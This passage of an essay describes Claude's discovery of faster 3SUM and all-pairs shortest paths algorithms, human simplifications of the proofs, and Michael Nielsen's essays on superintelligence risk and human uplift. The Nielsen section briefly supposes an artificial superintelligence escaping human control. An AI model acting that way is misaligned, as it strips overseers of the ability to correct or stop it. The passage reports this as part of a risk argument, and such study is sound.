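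A few weeks later, something like that village formed around two textbook problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the standard method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the standard method takes about *n*³. Researchers had failed for decades to lower either exponent. They had come to assume that nobody could, and had used that assumption to build a theory of which other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first change saves only about 1% of the steps even with no extra overhead, so its importance is theoretical. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and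 verified the main results with a proof checker.

The algorithm depends on multiplying two tables of numbers, one with *N* rows and *D* columns and the other with *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. The product has *N*² entries, but at most *N*²/√*D* of them are needed. Calculating the needed entries one by one takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and calculating the whole product takes slightly more than *N*². Claude started from a 1982 method for the whole product and left out the operations that serve only unneeded entries. The published version of this takes about *N*²/*D*<sup>0.063</sup> steps, fewer than the number of entries in the product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

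They then worked to understand the algorithm, simplify it and make it readable. They also strengthened it and derived further results, such as a faster way to answer questions about overlapping sets when the questions arrive one at a time. For years, people in the field had proved that if one problem was easy then another would be too, mostly to argue that both were hard. Because of those earlier proofs, the new speed-up also applied to many other problems.

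Others continued to simplify the proof. Within days, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a shorter argument based on writing each wanted entry as the sum of six products minus a seventh. The seventh is used only for that entry, but the other six come from a common pool and can each be used for many entries, which reduces the computation. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, count seven pages for this part of the proof, compared with about eighteen in the original.

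Chan and colleagues then found a different way to solve 3SUM, without matrices. They write each number in binary and treat it as the set of positions where it has a 1. If two numbers share no positions, adding them combines their sets. For example, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010, and their sum, 7, is 111. A fairly simple method exists for combining sets. Most pairs do share positions, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random many times, until any relevant pair is likely to have shared no positions at least once. The solution takes about five pages. As an "unintended byproduct", it gave a faster algorithm for finding five, seven or any larger odd number of entries with a given sum, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as an open question.

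This is good evidence for the medalists' view, because a simpler explanation led to a result that did not seem reachable from the first proof. Chan and colleagues also came across an AI-generated solution on a website, already checked by computer, that appeared to use the same idea about sets. Nobody had written an explanation of it, and an unexplained proof does little to help the next person, even if it is correct.

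Karingula and Lovett's project is weaker evidence that explaining will remain human work. They directed and checked it, but they used a large swarm of AI agents to look for simplifications and developed the text with ChatGPT and Codex. Machines can evidently help with the part of mathematics that the medalists wanted to protect. Only the last step, a person's own understanding of the proof, can't be delegated.

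AI can help there as well. David Harvey had helped find what was then the fastest known algorithm for multiplying large integers. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers, which included a faster one. Harvey's commentary, *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), calls the improvement "utterly ridiculous", since most experts had thought the old speed was the best possible. He wrote the commentary himself, after extensive discussions with the public model Claude Fable 5.1 to understand the new algorithm. This use of AI is further from outsourcing and closer to what Carter and Nielsen call cognitive transformation, a change in the representations and operations that a person thinks with. But Harvey also wrote that such a system solves hard problems "far better than any human", and doubted that people could be taken seriously as authors of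 research papers for much longer.

These results are hard to reconcile with the limit that Microsoft Research drew in May. Archer and Wiltsche could reply that Claude only recombined published ideas, some more than forty years old. But much human mathematics does the same, and two experts who knew the literature had missed this combination. If such a discovery does not count as a new conceptual relation, the limit no longer rules out much that a research mathematician would want to do.

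### Nielsen on superintelligence and augmented people

Nielsen's writing on AI has changed subject since 2017, when he and Carter proposed using it to discover new tools for thought. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Nielsen thinks ASI could escape human control, which is the focus of most discussion of its dangers, but he regards this as one case of a wider problem, which is how much power ASI would give to whoever or whatever uses it.

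He starts from the claim that deep understanding of nature serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and also to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had only one of them. An ASI would make discoveries much faster, and one of them might be what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Training the system to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough, because somebody else would build or modify one that complied. He compares this to fire, where people became safer by changing buildings, materials and institutions rather than by inventing a harmless match. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on such protection.

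Nielsen concludes that much work on making AI obedient increases the danger, because it makes the products more attractive and speeds up their development. After he published the talk, Matuschak asked him for the best critiques of it, and Nielsen added a long postscript trying to supply them. The weakest part of his argument is probably the assumption that a recipe for ruin exists. He thinks one very likely does, but admits that this belief rests on intuition and that well-informed people with other backgrounds find it extremely unlikely.

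If the danger lies in power, it should not matter much whether a machine or an enhanced person holds it. Nielsen drew this conclusion in 2025 about "uplift", his term for brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and similar ways of raising human abilities. He thought uplift would probably increase the danger, and might also let a company or regulator reshape people's thoughts. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) is less certain. He says that uplift could speed up the same technological race, but that it is unclear whether it makes the underlying problem better or worse.

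He does not apply the argument to ordinary tools for thought in either essay, so what follows is inference. His premise covers them, since the physicists who built the bomb relied on mathematical notation. But much of his fear is that ASI would let people without expertise or resources do what now requires both. A tool that works by teaching its user lowers that barrier slowly, because the user still has to learn. Outsourcing can remove it altogether, since someone given a finished virus design does not need to understand it.

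Learning does not make people harmless, and Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin gas and whose members included trained scientists. He also describes biologists who had been working toward mirror bacteria, organisms built from reversed molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. They understood the subject well enough to see the danger, published a warning and gave up the work. So there is some reason to think augmentation is the safer use of AI, provided it can be separated from using AI to get finished answers. In practice, customers can use the same model for either. Nielsen writes that he struggles from day to day with a similar difficulty. He expects even work on defenses to depend more and more on AI, which strengthens the companies he is worried about.
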